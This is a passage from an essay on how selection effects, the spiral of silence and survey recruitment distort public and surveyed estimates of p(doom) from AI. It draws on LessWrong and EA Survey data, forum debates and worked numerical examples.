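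A LessWrong reader with a high p(doom) may be in that position, knowing that others on the forum share the worry but most of the profession does not. If Nekmat's result carries over, such a reader would be more outspoken on the forum than if people elsewhere agreed too. But the evidence on polls is mixed. Nekmat cites an earlier experiment in which agreement with national polls emboldened people on social media more than agreement with friends and family did.

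People may misjudge the climate of opinion. Zerback and Fawzi (2016), in *Can online exemplars trigger a spiral of silence?*, found that a fairly small number of online comments considerably changed how much public support people perceived for evicting violent immigrants. A handful of prolific posters could likewise give a newcomer a wrong idea of what the AI safety community believes. *Modelling Spirals of Silence and Echo Chambers* describes a computer simulation in which people learn from their neighbours' reactions whether to speak. If members of the minority interact slightly more with one another, they get more support for what they say, while members of the majority are mostly challenged and stop talking. A simulation can show only that this outcome is possible, but it does mean that the view voiced most often in a community may not be the most common one, even when nobody is deliberately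 hiding anything.

### When certainty cancels the effect

Noelle-Neumann used the term "hard core" for people who had already shown that they would not go quiet. Matthes, Rios Morrison and Schemer (2010), in *A Spiral of Silence for Some*, proposed that felt certainty identifies these people in advance, and tested this with data from three surveys. The opinion climate predicted whether people with low or moderate certainty in their view would express it, but the researchers found no such effect among people with high certainty.

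This result partly answers Moscovici's objection, because a survey can measure certainty separately from outspokenness. It also helps explain why the average correlations are so small, since a study that mixes certain and uncertain people averages the effect among the uncertain with the lack of one among the certain. For p(doom), it implies that someone who is sure of 2%, or of 95%, will be about as ready to say so among people who expect a catastrophe as among people who laugh at the idea.

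The finding of Matthes and colleagues doesn't show how often people with high certainty speak. They could be equally talkative in friendly and hostile company, or equally reserved in both. But Nekmat, reviewing earlier work, writes that people who are confident their opinions are correct are more likely to express them publicly on controversial issues, whatever others think. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because repeating an opinion makes people feel surer of what they think. A researcher who gives her p(doom) in every interview may have become certain by doing so.

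The opinion climate can also affect how certain people are. In Noelle-Neumann's account, people who see their view losing support grow less sure of it before they stop talking. Someone who joins a group worried about AI catastrophe, firmly convinced that the risk is 2%, may be unsure of that estimate a year later and only then go quiet. A survey that measured certainty at that point would record this person as unsure but would not show the group's influence.

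### Being clear and being right

Felt certainty has two components, which Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007) separated in *Unpacking attitude certainty*: clarity, the sense of knowing what one's own view is, and correctness, the sense that the view is right. Stating an opinion repeatedly increases clarity, while learning that most other people share it increases correctness. A person can have one without the other. For example, someone may know that her gut feeling is 50% but see no reason for anyone else to adopt it, whereas someone who says 50% because she has no idea lacks both clarity and correctness.

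Correctness seems to matter more for how combatively people argue. Rios, DeMarree and Statzer (2014), in *Attitude Certainty and Conflict Style*, studied how people respond to someone who disagrees with them. They counted attempts to dominate the discussion or force an opinion on the other person as competitive. People who felt that their attitude was correct tended to send more competitive messages, but clarity did not predict such messages.

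In four studies published in 2015, Cheatham and Tormala distinguished wanting to share an opinion from wanting to persuade others of it. Clarity (being sure what one's opinion is) and correctness (being sure it is right) both contributed to the wish to share, but only correctness contributed to the wish to persuade. Answering a survey is closer to sharing, while writing a newspaper article about AI catastrophe is closer to persuading. If the distinction applies to p(doom), surveys should attract people who are clear about their estimate, including some who would never try to persuade anyone of it, and public campaigns should draw mainly on people who believe their estimate is right. Agreement from others strengthens the sense of being right, so people from close-knit circles should be especially common among campaigners, whether they campaign to stop AI development or to ridicule the fear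 of it.

### Do extreme opinions travel further?

The clearest evidence that extreme opinions in themselves make people speak up comes from online reviews; none of these experiments shows it. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) analysed more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that ratings on most platforms clustered at the ends of the scale. They concluded that an important reason was self-selection, with customers more inclined to review a very good or very bad experience than a mediocre one.

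If public p(doom) estimates followed the same pattern, too many of them would be near 0% or 100%, as the hypothesis about extreme estimates predicts. But a customer who gives three stars out of five usually has nothing urgent to report, whereas a researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 50%, or even 20%, has good reason to warn the public. The nearest equivalent of the three-star customer may be someone at 2% or 3%, who takes the danger too seriously to mock it but not seriously enough to campaign about it. If so, public debate would be missing low estimates rather than middling ones, and the published average would be too high.

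Reviews also don't measure certainty. A customer who hated a hotel is usually very sure of that opinion, so the large number of one-star reviews could reflect strong feeling, certainty or both. To separate the two for p(doom), a researcher would have to compare people who give the same estimate but differ in how certain they are of it.

### A prediction for forums and workplaces

Most of this research concerns political and moral disputes, whereas p(doom) is a forecast. The theory does have some support outside politics. *Are Chinese Netizens Willing to Speak Out?*, a study of public reactions to food safety controversies, reports that earlier tests, including some on childhood vaccination and genetically modified food, generally supported it, though the size of the effect varied. These topics resemble AI risk more than socialism does, because they mix disputed facts with moral accusations.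 But people usually take one of two sides on vaccination, while p(doom) can be any probability. An unsure person who believes 40% can say 15%, or speak of "a real risk", instead of staying silent, and a study that counts only who speaks would miss that he had softened his answer.

The Harvard polls recorded both respondents' estimates and how certain they felt, but only for a self-selected audience. A proper test would start with a list of researchers, ask each one privately what they believe, how certain they are and what they think their colleagues believe, and then observe who states an estimate in public. Without such data, the following prediction is an inference from other topics.

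| Setting | Unsure person with a low estimate | Unsure person with a high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forum where worry seems to prevail | Tends to go quiet | Tends to speak |
| Workplace where scepticism seems to prevail | Tends to speak | Tends to go quiet |

People who are certain of their estimate should be about equally ready to speak on the forum and at the workplace. Visible estimates would therefore be too high on the forum and too low at the workplace, even if the same people belonged to both. Thurre and colleagues faced a similar uncertainty when they studied attitudes to immigration and the European Union in 15 countries. They declined to predict which side would fall silent, because nationalist opinions had become more visible but older norms of tolerance might still silence people with nationalist views.

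In an invented group of 100 researchers, half put p(doom) at 5% and half at 50%, so the mean is 27.5%. In each half, 20 people are certain of their view and 30 are unsure. Certain people speak with probability 50% in either setting, while unsure people speak with probability 40% where their view seems to prevail and 20% where it doesn't. On the worried forum, an average of 22 people with high estimates and 16 with low ones would speak, and the mean of the voiced estimates would be about 31%. At the sceptical workplace, 16 people with high estimates and 22 with low ones would speak, and the mean would be about 24%. If nobody were certain, the two means would be 35% and 20%, so the certain people cut the gap between the settings by more than half.

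Selection effects also distort how sure each side appears. In the example, 40% of the people in each half are certain. But at the workplace, 10 of the 16 who voice a high estimate are certain (63%), compared with 10 of the 22 who voice a low one (45%). A colleague who listened to both groups would conclude that people who fear a catastrophe are unusually sure. On the forum, the sceptics would seem unusually sure instead.

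## Who joins the AI safety community and who states an estimate in public

People who think AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe have little reason to make a career of preventing one. They also have little reason to spend years explaining why they read the arguments and rejected them. Both tendencies should raise the estimates the public hears. But some members of the community have made a serious case that many of their colleagues hold higher estimates than they state. Hardly anyone has measured either effect directly, so most of the evidence is what people on discussion forums report about themselves and the people they know.

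### Joining and leaving

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked AI experts and forecasters with excellent records how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median was 3% and the forecasters' was 0.38%. After the results appeared in 2023, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to become AI safety experts, and that these experts then gain money and status by inflating it.

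Another commenter replied that selection also affects the forecasters, since worried ones may have left to work on AI safety. Suppose that 90 of 100 forecasters put the risk at 1% and the other ten put it at 20%, so their mean is 2.9%. If five of those ten move to AI safety, the mean among the remaining forecasters falls to 2%, but the median stays at 1%. The tournament's headline figures were medians, so departures could explain little of the eightfold gap unless a large part of the profession had left.

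Selection into AI safety may not explain much of it either. A participant in a follow-up study thought many of the tournament's experts had considered existential risk from AI hardly more than an average AI researcher would, but later became less sure of this. One could also accuse specialists in nuclear war or climate change of exaggerating the danger for money or status, and AI companies gain by playing it down. Since these motives could apply in any field and to either side of the dispute, they can't show whose estimate is wrong.

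People also leave the field, and those who become less worried may be more likely to go. Some members argue that people become more pessimistic the more seriously they think about AI risk, and take this as a sign that the pessimists are right. Selective departure could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 100 people join with an estimate of 20%. Five years later, half have moved down to 10% and half up to 30%, so the average is unchanged. If 40% of those who moved down have left, but only 10% of those who moved up, then 75 people remain and their mean is 22%. Anyone comparing them with new recruits would conclude that experience makes people more worried. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum offered to bet that something similar is true of biosecurity and climate change and, at slightly longer odds, of national defence.

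Researchers would have to follow individuals over time to separate the effect of learning about AI risk from the effect of optimists leaving the field. The critic's opponent, an academic who had moved into full-time work on AI alignment, reported having started out as an optimist and grown steadily more pessimistic. Other people's departures can't explain that change, but anyone who had grown more optimistic and left the field was unlikely to be on the forum describing it.

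Lowering one's estimate may also be socially difficult. One professional forecaster observed that believing AI risk is high seems fairly central to the identity of rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong. The forecaster's own views had been moving towards theirs but were still far from a p(doom) above 50%. If the observation is right, some people who become less worried will stay in the community and keep quiet about the change, and others will gradually leave.

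Insiders disagree about how worried the people who stay in the community are. The same critic named three organisations, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose staff seemed to take practical problems with AI very seriously without expecting human extinction. Someone else replied that acquaintances at the institute put the chance of extinction far above 10%, though the two may have been describing different staff.

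### The arguments that circulate

In January 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that selection affects arguments as well as people. People who fear a catastrophe look for arguments that the risk is high, refine them and teach them to others, while people who don't fear one mostly work on something else. A newcomer could therefore judge every argument fairly and still end up with an estimate that is too high.

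Suppose there are ten good arguments that the risk is higher than it first appears, and ten equally good arguments that it is lower. After years of work, mostly by worried people, eight of the arguments for a higher risk are in circulation, but only three of those for a lower one. A newcomer starts with an estimate of 10%, and each argument multiplies or divides the odds by 1.3. Hearing all twenty would leave the estimate at 10%, but hearing only the eleven in circulation raises it to 29%.

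Surveying every community member would not reveal this problem, because members would sincerely report the estimates the arguments had led them to.

Few counterarguments may circulate because few are any good. The alignment researcher who had grown more pessimistic took roughly this view, saying that arguments for a low p(doom) rarely engage with the strongest arguments for a high one. AI companies also have the money and the motive to look for good arguments that the risk is low, which limits how one-sided the search can be. The critic answered that people who have considered the case for doom and rejected it have far less incentive to promote their views, so nobody knows how many of them there are.

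The two also disagreed about who counts as well informed. The alignment researcher thought that most people who give low estimates, including top forecasters, had missed important points. The critic called it special pleading to dismiss sceptics for not having absorbed an enormous literature. Requiring people to have read it also creates a selection effect, because many who find the early material unconvincing will stop, and those who finish will mostly be people who were persuaded enough to continue.

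### Why high estimates may be easier to hear

People who are worried about AI have both a motive to speak and an audience. A developer who built a tool for searching 392 podcast episodes, from shows such as 80,000 Hours and AXRP, collected what guests had said about p(doom) and presented the range as 10% to 99%. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, gave 90–99%. The philosopher Will MacAskill gave 10–20%, called himself optimistic, and thought his estimate was among the lowest in serious circles.

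A reader objected that people who appear on AI safety podcasts, or who use the term p(doom) at all, are a self-selected group with higher estimates, and the developer agreed. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng rarely appear on those shows, and when they do, they tend to dispute the question instead of giving a number. A list of stated estimates would therefore omit them even if they were interviewed as often as anyone else.

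Some sceptics may have no estimate to give. A contributor to the discussion of *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* doubts that most machine learning researchers have anything in mind that a subjective probability would represent well, and suggests that many simply filter out a hypothesis that seems to lack evidence. If so, they have no estimate for a more persistent interviewer to uncover. Leaving these people out of an average makes the profession look more worried than it is, but recording them as 0% gives them a confidence they never expressed.

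There is some direct evidence that worried people say more. Rob Bensinger ran the 2021 survey of safety researchers in which the median estimate was 30%. He noticed that respondents who gave high probabilities were much more likely to leave substantive comments. He did not know why. Everyone in this comparison had already answered the survey, so the difference was only in who chose to explain their answers. The comments alone would therefore overrepresent the community's pessimists.

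People may also speak up for reasons unrelated to worry, though. Scientific American quotes the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, who did not respond to an AI Impacts survey invitation. She suspects that such surveys attract people who get less email or want to be heard, often junior researchers. This would bias the average estimate only if junior and senior researchers had different estimates.

One forum user in the effective altruism movement with sceptical leanings reported no massive social pressure and no censorship worth mentioning, but said the community had largely overlooked the sceptical arguments. Being overlooked could discourage a person from writing more, even if nobody penalises them. Another participant pointed out that this user's estimate was close to the community's median and that Vasco Grilo's was far lower. Grilo confirmed this in the same discussion, putting the chance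 of human extinction within ten years at about one in a million, roughly his own chance of being killed by lightning in that time. So at least some people with very low estimates state them publicly, even on a forum where worry is common.

### Why people may keep a high estimate to themselves

The argument that people hold back their real estimates in public took shape in April 2021, in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. In the report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Bensinger worried that members of the effective altruism movement habitually published low figures. Besides the 80,000 Hours range of 1% to 10%, he cited a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years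 at "at least 10%". Such a lower bound can be honest and sufficient for the decision at hand, but readers remember the 10% and never learn the actual estimate.

Later that spring, after his survey had produced higher figures than most earlier public estimates, Bensinger listed reasons why people with high estimates might not state them publicly. One was that calling a catastrophe likely makes a person sound like a doomsday prophet rather than a sober scientist who thinks the risk is small but worth worrying about. He thought a similar fear of seeming alarmist had led many scientists and institutions to understate the danger of COVID-19 in early 2020.

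Fear of causing panic could have the same effect. A frightened public might push governments into poorly designed regulation, or even encourage countries to race for the technology. People with higher estimates may expect more harm from publishing them. This fear could also affect confidential surveys, since their results become public, but Bensinger noted that respondents might feel less responsible for one answer among many.

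He also expected people to avoid defending an unusual view. He argued that most intellectuals assume by default that the world will stay fairly safe and stable. Anyone who departs from that assumption has to answer more challenges, and may decide that giving an estimate isn't worth the effort. But the default depends on the audience, and on a forum where most people are worried, someone who says 1% has to answer more challenges.

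Optimists about AI might also speak up more for a reason unrelated to fear. They often think that society is generally competent and well coordinated, so they would expect public debate to do more good than harm and join it more readily. Finally, Bensinger pointed out that few people had published estimates, so chance mattered. If the first to publish happened to be optimists, other optimists might have felt encouraged and pessimists discouraged. This resembles the spiral of silence, except that the initial imbalance is accidental.

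These reasons make reticence plausible but don't show how common it is, and three people who knew the field well disagreed about their colleagues' opinions. Bensinger relied mainly on years of conversations and correspondence with researchers at several organisations. In the discussion of the draft report, Carlsmith replied that the specialists he had consulted outside MIRI gave him a somewhat different picture. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted Bensinger's account of what researchers believed and offered to bet against it, which led to the survey.

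Carlsmith also saw a risk that people may overstate their estimates to err on the side of caution, just as they may understate them to avoid seeming alarmist. He had tried to do neither, and his own range ran from 0.1% to 40%. Depending on the person, being "conservative" can mean giving a low number to avoid embarrassment or a high one so that nobody neglects the danger.

### Saying less than one believes

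People can also hold back by understating their views. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of the book discussed at the Harvard talk, argued in 2025 that people who are very worried about AI too often speak as though they were only slightly worried. He urged them to find a position they have the courage to hold and to state it as if it were obvious and sensible.

Soares gives examples of how someone can join the debate while hiding their estimate. A person who mainly fears superintelligence might talk about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because everyone agrees this would be bad. Another, who thinks the danger is substantial, might say the subject deserves attention even if the chance is very small. His example of courage is telling someone that AI is "your most likely cause of death", if the speaker believes it.

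Softened statements can lower the average of public estimates more than silence does. If ten people who put the chance of catastrophe at 40% stay silent, a collector of public estimates misses ten high estimates. If all ten instead speak of "a small but serious risk", the collector may record ten low estimates. The odds rule can't correct for this, because it assumes that everyone who speaks states their true view.

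A commenter on Soares's post described one possible result. The commenter had often found that readers hostile to effective altruism believed the movement wants people to worry about AI because of a tiny chance of a terrible outcome, and that this argument is manipulative. Soares blamed such impressions partly on worried people who fall back on the argument from small probabilities. But some people use that argument because they actually think the probability is small.

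Soares wrote that almost nobody who had studied the issues thought the chance of danger was really small, but he may have misjudged how many such people there are. One commenter gave the example of Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who had criticised the case for doom in detail and whose p(doom) the commenter remembered as about 1%. Another reader had met other educated sceptics with estimates that low or lower. Soares answered that he had allowed for exceptions. Still, as president of an institute known for high estimates, he is likely to hear from many more people who share his worry than from people who have looked into it and lost interest.

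### Do anonymous surveys reveal higher estimates?

If people with high estimates are afraid to state them publicly, estimates collected in confidence should be higher than those published under their names. Bensinger's survey seemed to fit this prediction. Michael Aird, who kept a database of existential risk estimates, compared the survey's results with about fifteen earlier estimates and found that they ranked about fourth highest. They were higher than the estimates from Carlsmith and the philosopher Toby Ord, but lower than the one from Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety work.

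Aird then objected that three earlier anonymous surveys had asked somewhat similar questions and had all produced notably lower figures than Bensinger's. If confidentiality made people more willing to state their true fears, it should have done so in those surveys too.

| Estimate | Given anonymously? | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on global catastrophic risks, 2008 | Yes | Median 5%, extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 |
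| Machine learning authors, 2016 | Yes | Median 5%, no date |
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | Yes | Median 10%, at any time |
| Ord, 2020 | No | 10% by 2100 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | No | 5% by 2070 |

The anonymous medians are no higher than the two attributed estimates, which is evidence against a large, general reluctance to state high estimates publicly. But the questions and time limits differ, and two people are far too few to represent everyone in the field who has given a public estimate.

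Another participant replied that only the 2020 survey was a fair comparison, since the 2008 conference was long ago and machine learning researchers reason differently about the subject. This participant had answered the survey run by Clarke and colleagues and remembered feeling uneasy about giving 65% when respected members of the movement would probably say 10%. They answered honestly anyway, believing the answers were anonymous. But after two conversations with people who might be put off by high numbers, they noticed that they had given uncharacteristically low probabilities of transformative AI arriving soon.

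These recollections come closer to a test than any of the survey comparisons because they concern the same person speaking in different settings. They suggest that some people unintentionally adjust the estimates they give in conversation, and that confidentiality reduces the discomfort but doesn't remove it. However, the conversations were about when AI would arrive, not how likely it was to cause a catastrophe.

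The participant suggested another way to reconcile the 2020 result with reticence. That survey might have reached more people with little expertise, who defer to what they take to be expert consensus. If experts understate their estimates in public, these people would give lower anonymous answers too. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because both high and low anonymous figures could then be attributed to reticence. The participant admitted to partly defending an initial intuition.

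Aird thought the best explanation was that something about Bensinger's survey had attracted people with high estimates or encouraged respondents to give them. Bensinger himself had suggested that respondents might have been influenced by the preceding forum debate, or by knowing that he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high. The survey was also not strictly anonymous, because the data included respondents' names until Bensinger removed them for publication.

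Forecasts of the survey's results are ambiguous in the same way. Six people predicted the median answer to its first question, which was about a failure to do enough technical safety research, and five of them guessed too low. They may have relied on public estimates that left out the high ones, or they may have judged the community correctly and the survey overstated the community's worry.

### Inferring estimates from posts on X

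A computer can try to infer the p(doom) of people who never state one from what they write about AI. A participant in a fellowship on using AI to improve human reasoning tried this on X. He began with about 50 accounts he considered focused on high-quality discussion of AI, then expanded the set through the accounts they followed. He used a language model to assess each account's relevance from up to 1,000 of its recent posts, and ranked accounts higher if many others in the network followed them.

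For the leading accounts, the model then used the posts and a web search to find the owner's employer and a rough p(doom). The researcher also collected about 400,000 posts from some 740 accounts, had the model summarise each owner's views, and grouped the summaries into five camps. One camp expects superintelligence to kill everyone by default. Another doubts that current methods will lead to human-level AI and wants more attention on present harms.

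Analysing people's ordinary posts can include sceptics who decline to give a number. The sample is still selective, because a person has to be on X, write about AI and have followers within a network that grew from 50 hand-picked accounts. The researcher also excluded accounts with more than 300,000 followers, which removed LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics.

The inferred numbers are a greater weakness. When a person has published an estimate, the model can use it, but otherwise it has to infer one from tone and subject matter. It may assign 80% to someone who posts daily about catastrophe but believes the probability is 15%, and someone who softens their views in the way Soares describes will seem less worried than they are. An inferred p(doom) therefore measures how alarmed people sound, which may differ from what they believe.

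Even explicit estimates can be recorded incorrectly. The summary of podcast guests mentioned earlier puts both the writer Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo at around 20%, although Kokotajlo had publicly given 70% in 2024. He may have changed his mind, but the two had appeared together on a podcast, so a tool could have attributed Alexander's estimate to him.

A model can misinterpret what people write. In a companion analysis of posts about AI on the social networks Bluesky and Truth Social, GPT-5 extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each network, and sometimes cited a post in support of the opposite of what its author meant because it failed to detect a joke or sarcasm. The write-up described 64% of the Bluesky claims as "very negative", but a reader noticed that the chart appeared to show 64% as somewhat negative and only 15% as very negative. One of the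 two researchers agreed this was worth pointing out and called the work fairly low-effort and exploratory. Comparing the estimates a model infers with the ones people state would give some idea of the error, but only for people who state a number, and their views may be easier to infer than other people's.

### What a signature shows

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The number of signatures shows that concern about the pace of AI development extends well beyond the few employees who give interviews. A joint letter makes it easier to speak up, since signers don't have to act alone or defend a personal estimate.

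The letter also can't show whether people with high estimates are more likely to speak up, because a signature doesn't reveal the signer's p(doom). An employee who puts the risk at 3% may sign because they find even that unacceptable, or because they worry about jobs or cyberattacks. A colleague who puts it at 60% may leave the letter unsigned because they think slowing down is futile, because their employer might object, or because they never received it.

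The number of signatures on the letter doesn't show whether employees with a high p(doom) were more likely to sign. Suppose the letter reached 10,000 employees, of whom 2,000 had a p(doom) above 10%, and 1,100 people signed. If 900 of the signers came from those 2,000 and 200 from the other 8,000, the employees with the higher estimates were 18 times as likely to sign. If 220 came from the 2,000 and 880 from the others, both groups were equally likely to sign.

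## The LessWrong and effective altruism community surveys

Community surveys can reach some of the people who don't sign open letters, and can ask them both how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how active they are. LessWrong readers have held such surveys since 2009, and the effective altruism movement since 2014. Both surveys circulate as open links, so their response rates can't be calculated.

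### How LessWrong finds its respondents

Screwtape, a pseudonymous volunteer who organises meetups, runs the LessWrong census. The main invitation is a post on the site. The 2025 post, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), welcomed people who feel only loosely attached to the community and anyone willing to answer just the first few questions. It also mentioned the old custom of upvoting people who comment that they took the survey. Upvotes count towards karma, the site's reputation score, so this reward offers nothing to readers without an account.

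Turnout varies widely. The census had 3,083 respondents in 2016, 61 in 2020, 186 in 2022, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. According to *2022 Survey Results*, 172 of that year's 186 respondents answered in the first week, so occasional visitors to the site probably missed it. In 2023 Screwtape promoted the census in different places at different times. About 76% of respondents came from LessWrong, 17% from the chat platform Discord, and 16 people from a single podcast. Because of a busy December, Screwtape promoted the 2024 census less, and the number of respondents halved.

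Some groups shrank much more than others.

| Respondents | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had never taken the census before | 349 | 119 | −66% |
| Had taken an earlier census | 166 | 140 | −16% |
| Had never posted or commented on LessWrong | 233 | 90 | −61% |
| Had posted or commented | 316 | 183 | −42% |

A more likely explanation is that only devoted members find the census without a reminder, though the site's readership may have changed between the two years. In 2024, 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the site's front page. Screwtape refused to believe that this was true of LessWrong users in general and attributed it to the kind of person who takes the survey.

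The census also misses much of the AI safety community and includes many people outside it. Screwtape skips most of the site's posts about AI, and supposes that other readers read only those. A researcher who visits only for the AI posts may never open the census. In the 2024 census, 24% of respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, 29% answered "sorta", and 47% said no.

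### The risk question in 2024

The 2024 census stayed open for 33 days. Its question on global catastrophic risk received 236 answers, with a median of 30% and a mean of 38.7%. The standard deviation was 31 percentage points, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to about 65%.

The meaning of the 30% is less clear. In LessWrong censuses in the 2010s, respondents estimated the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe that wiped out more than 90% of people, so a high number was the optimistic answer. The 2024 results include only a label, "P(Global catastrophic risk, fixed)", not the question's wording. "Fixed" suggests that Screwtape had reversed the question or the answers to match the label, in which case the median respondent saw a 30% chance of catastrophe. If the question was still about survival, the median chance of catastrophe was 70%. A reader of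 the 2023 results had complained that the labels didn't explain what some of the questions were.

On either reading, the question covers risks other than AI, so someone who fears a pandemic or a nuclear war could answer 30% and put the risk from AI at 2%. A question about deaths may also leave out an AI takeover that most people survive. None of the 2024 probability questions was about extinction caused by AI.

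Of the 279 respondents, 43 (15%) skipped the catastrophe question. Few of them are likely to have skipped it because of its subject, since 33 people skipped the question about whether the Earth is flat. The survey's length is a more likely reason. The plan for the following year's survey, *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* (2025), allowed for 95 questions, 47 of them before the section on probabilities, and respondents could submit the form at any point. At the extremes, the median would have moved to the 41st percentile of the answers given if all 43 had answered 0%, or to the 59th if all had answered 100%.

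A few answers near zero may be mistakes. The census asked for percentages and included a test question about a fair coin, which four people answered with 0.5 instead of 50. Someone who made the same mistake with an estimate of 30% would appear in the data at 0.3%. These four people are too few to move the median much, but it would be best to exclude them before counting extreme estimates.

### People who post and people who only read

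The census can help test whether worried people are more likely to speak up. Respondents report how they use LessWrong, from reading without an account to writing front-page posts, and are asked for a probability of catastrophe. Screwtape publishes the individual answers of everyone who agrees to share them. If worried people post more, people who post should give higher estimates than people who only read.

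Nobody appears to have published this comparison. The 2024 data could reveal only a large difference. About 90 respondents had never posted or commented, and 183 had. If 15% of each group skipped the catastrophe question, the difference between the groups' mean answers would have a margin of error of about 8.5 points. Adding the 2023 answers would help if the question was the same and people who answered in both years were counted only once.

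Comparing posters with quiet readers could understate the true gap, because quiet readers who complete a survey this long are probably more involved than most quiet readers. The comparison also measures whether people post on LessWrong at all, rather than whether they state a p(doom) there, and many people post about other subjects.

It would also remain unclear whether posters with high estimates post because they are worried or have become worried through years of discussion on the site. A similar question came up about training from the Center for Applied Rationality. In 2024, seven of 19 people who had attended felt very comfortable using a decision technique taught there, compared with 19 of 169 who hadn't. A reader asked whether the training had made people comfortable or had attracted those who already were, and Screwtape added a warning to the results.

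Another question in the same census, about how comfortable people felt speaking the truth against social pressure, comes closer to measuring willingness to speak. Of the 204 who answered, 74 felt very comfortable, 102 somewhat comfortable and 28 not at all comfortable. Screwtape found the answers hard to believe, and people may well overrate their own courage. Still, comparing the three groups' catastrophe estimates would show whether people who admit to feeling inhibited are more or less worried than the rest.

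### How the EA Survey finds its respondents

Rethink Priorities, which runs the EA Survey, says in *Methodology* that it uses a mixture of convenience and snowball sampling. Organisations advertise a link to the survey, anyone who sees it can take part, and participants pass it on. The target population is everyone who identifies with effective altruism or is influenced by its ideas, and nobody has a list of these people. Statistical weighting can't make up for this, because no census or election result shows the movement's actual composition.

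The 2020 survey had 2,056 respondents. Estimates of the number of active members ranged from about 4,700 to 13,000, so if every respondent was an active member, between 16% and 44% of active members took part. Rough checks on particular groups suggested response rates of 39% in the Oxford offices of several organisations in the movement, 40% among users of the Effective Altruism Forum, and 43% among members of local groups. Only 19% of the members of Giving What We Can, who pledge to donate part of their income, appeared in the 2018 survey. Some of them may not consider themselves effective altruists, but the gap fits Rethink Priorities' view that the survey under-represents less engaged people.

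Randomly sampling the general public instead would be impractical. The survey team once looked for people who had heard of effective altruism in a representative sample of 6,000 Americans. Around 150 plausibly knew what it was, and at most three seemed to have had any real involvement. At that rate, finding 100 involved people would take a sample of at least 200,000.

### The dispute over the 2014 survey

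An early critic of the survey's recruitment compared the 2014 edition to a study of Christians in Oxford that relies on local churches to publicize it. If the Catholic priest announces the study from the pulpit, the Anglican office puts it in a newsletter and the evangelical pastor declines to mention it, the study will conclude that Oxford's Christians are mostly Catholic and strongly opposed to abortion. Similarly, LessWrong had put the 2014 survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can had not emailed its members. LessWrong readers were known for worrying about AI, so this uneven recruitment could bias the survey's results on opinions about AI.

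The critic would not have been surprised if the survey had over-represented LessWrong readers by only 5–10%, or by a factor of three. With that much uncertainty about the bias, a surprising result should change a reader's estimate of the bias more than their estimate of the movement. Suppose a reader believes that 50% of effective altruists prioritise AI, give or take 5 points, and expects the survey to overstate this share by 15 points, give or take 20. The survey then reports 90%, which is 25 points more than the reader expected. If both uncertainties follow a normal curve, the reader should divide those 25 points between the two estimates in proportion to the squares of their uncertainties, 25 to 400. The estimate for the movement rises by only 1.5 points, and the estimate of the bias rises by 23.5.

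A member of the survey team replied that the team would have used a representative list of effective altruists, but none existed. The team had recorded which link each respondent followed and had also surveyed a random sample of the movement's Facebook group. But about 80% of that sample didn't answer, and the team doubted that the group represented the movement. The critic thought Facebook would at least be less skewed toward particular causes than LessWrong.

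Looking only at the respondents who came through Facebook would not have solved the problem. As the critic pointed out, some people who used the LessWrong link would have used the Facebook link if they had seen it first. Removing them would leave too few LessWrong readers instead of too many.

### Whether the route to the survey changes the answers

In 2020 the survey team tested how much recruitment could affect the results. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* compares respondents by the link they followed to the survey, including on whether they ranked a longtermist cause at least as highly as any other. Longtermist causes include AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to humanity's long-term future, so the test does not isolate opinions about AI.

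| How people reached the survey | Respondents | Ranked a longtermist cause top or joint top |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Forum | 407 | 57% |
| Facebook and other social media | 60 | 56% |
| Local groups | 313 | 51% |
| 80,000 Hours | 465 | 50% |
| Movement newsletter | 210 | 50% |
| Email to earlier respondents | 219 | 49% |
| Link shared by someone else | 208 | 48% |
| LessWrong or the Slate Star Codex forum on Reddit | 90 | 46% |
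| Giving What We Can | 37 | 25% |

The overall figure was 51%. The people who came through LessWrong and the related Reddit forum were slightly less longtermist than average, the opposite of what one would expect from the 2014 criticism. There were so few of them that leaving them out changes the overall figure by a fraction of a percentage point. But they were the least engaged group, averaging 2.6 on a five-point scale against 4.0 for those from the Effective Altruism Forum. LessWrong readers who were deeply involved in effective altruism may have used another link. Giving What We Can is the clear exception, and if the survey missed most of its members, 51% is too high for the movement as a whole.

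The team also compared people by whether they agreed to be surveyed again, on the theory that the most reluctant respondents resemble people who never respond. Among those who wanted no further contact, 46% put a longtermist cause first or joint first, compared with 51% of those willing to take the next EA Survey and 53% of those also willing to take additional surveys. These differences are consistent with longtermists answering more readily, but they are small. If 60% of the movement didn't respond, and those people resembled the most reluctant respondents, the true figure would be 48% instead of 51%.

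People who never respond may differ by more than that from people who respond once and then decline further contact. Rethink Priorities also warns against using this measure to adjust future results, because people could then make their answers count for more by refusing further contact.

The last test compared early and late respondents who had used the same kind of link. The first quarter of respondents were more engaged than the rest, but 50% of them put a longtermist cause top or joint top, compared with 51% in each later quarter. Among people who did respond, then, those who answered later were no less longtermist.

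### Engagement and the priority given to AI

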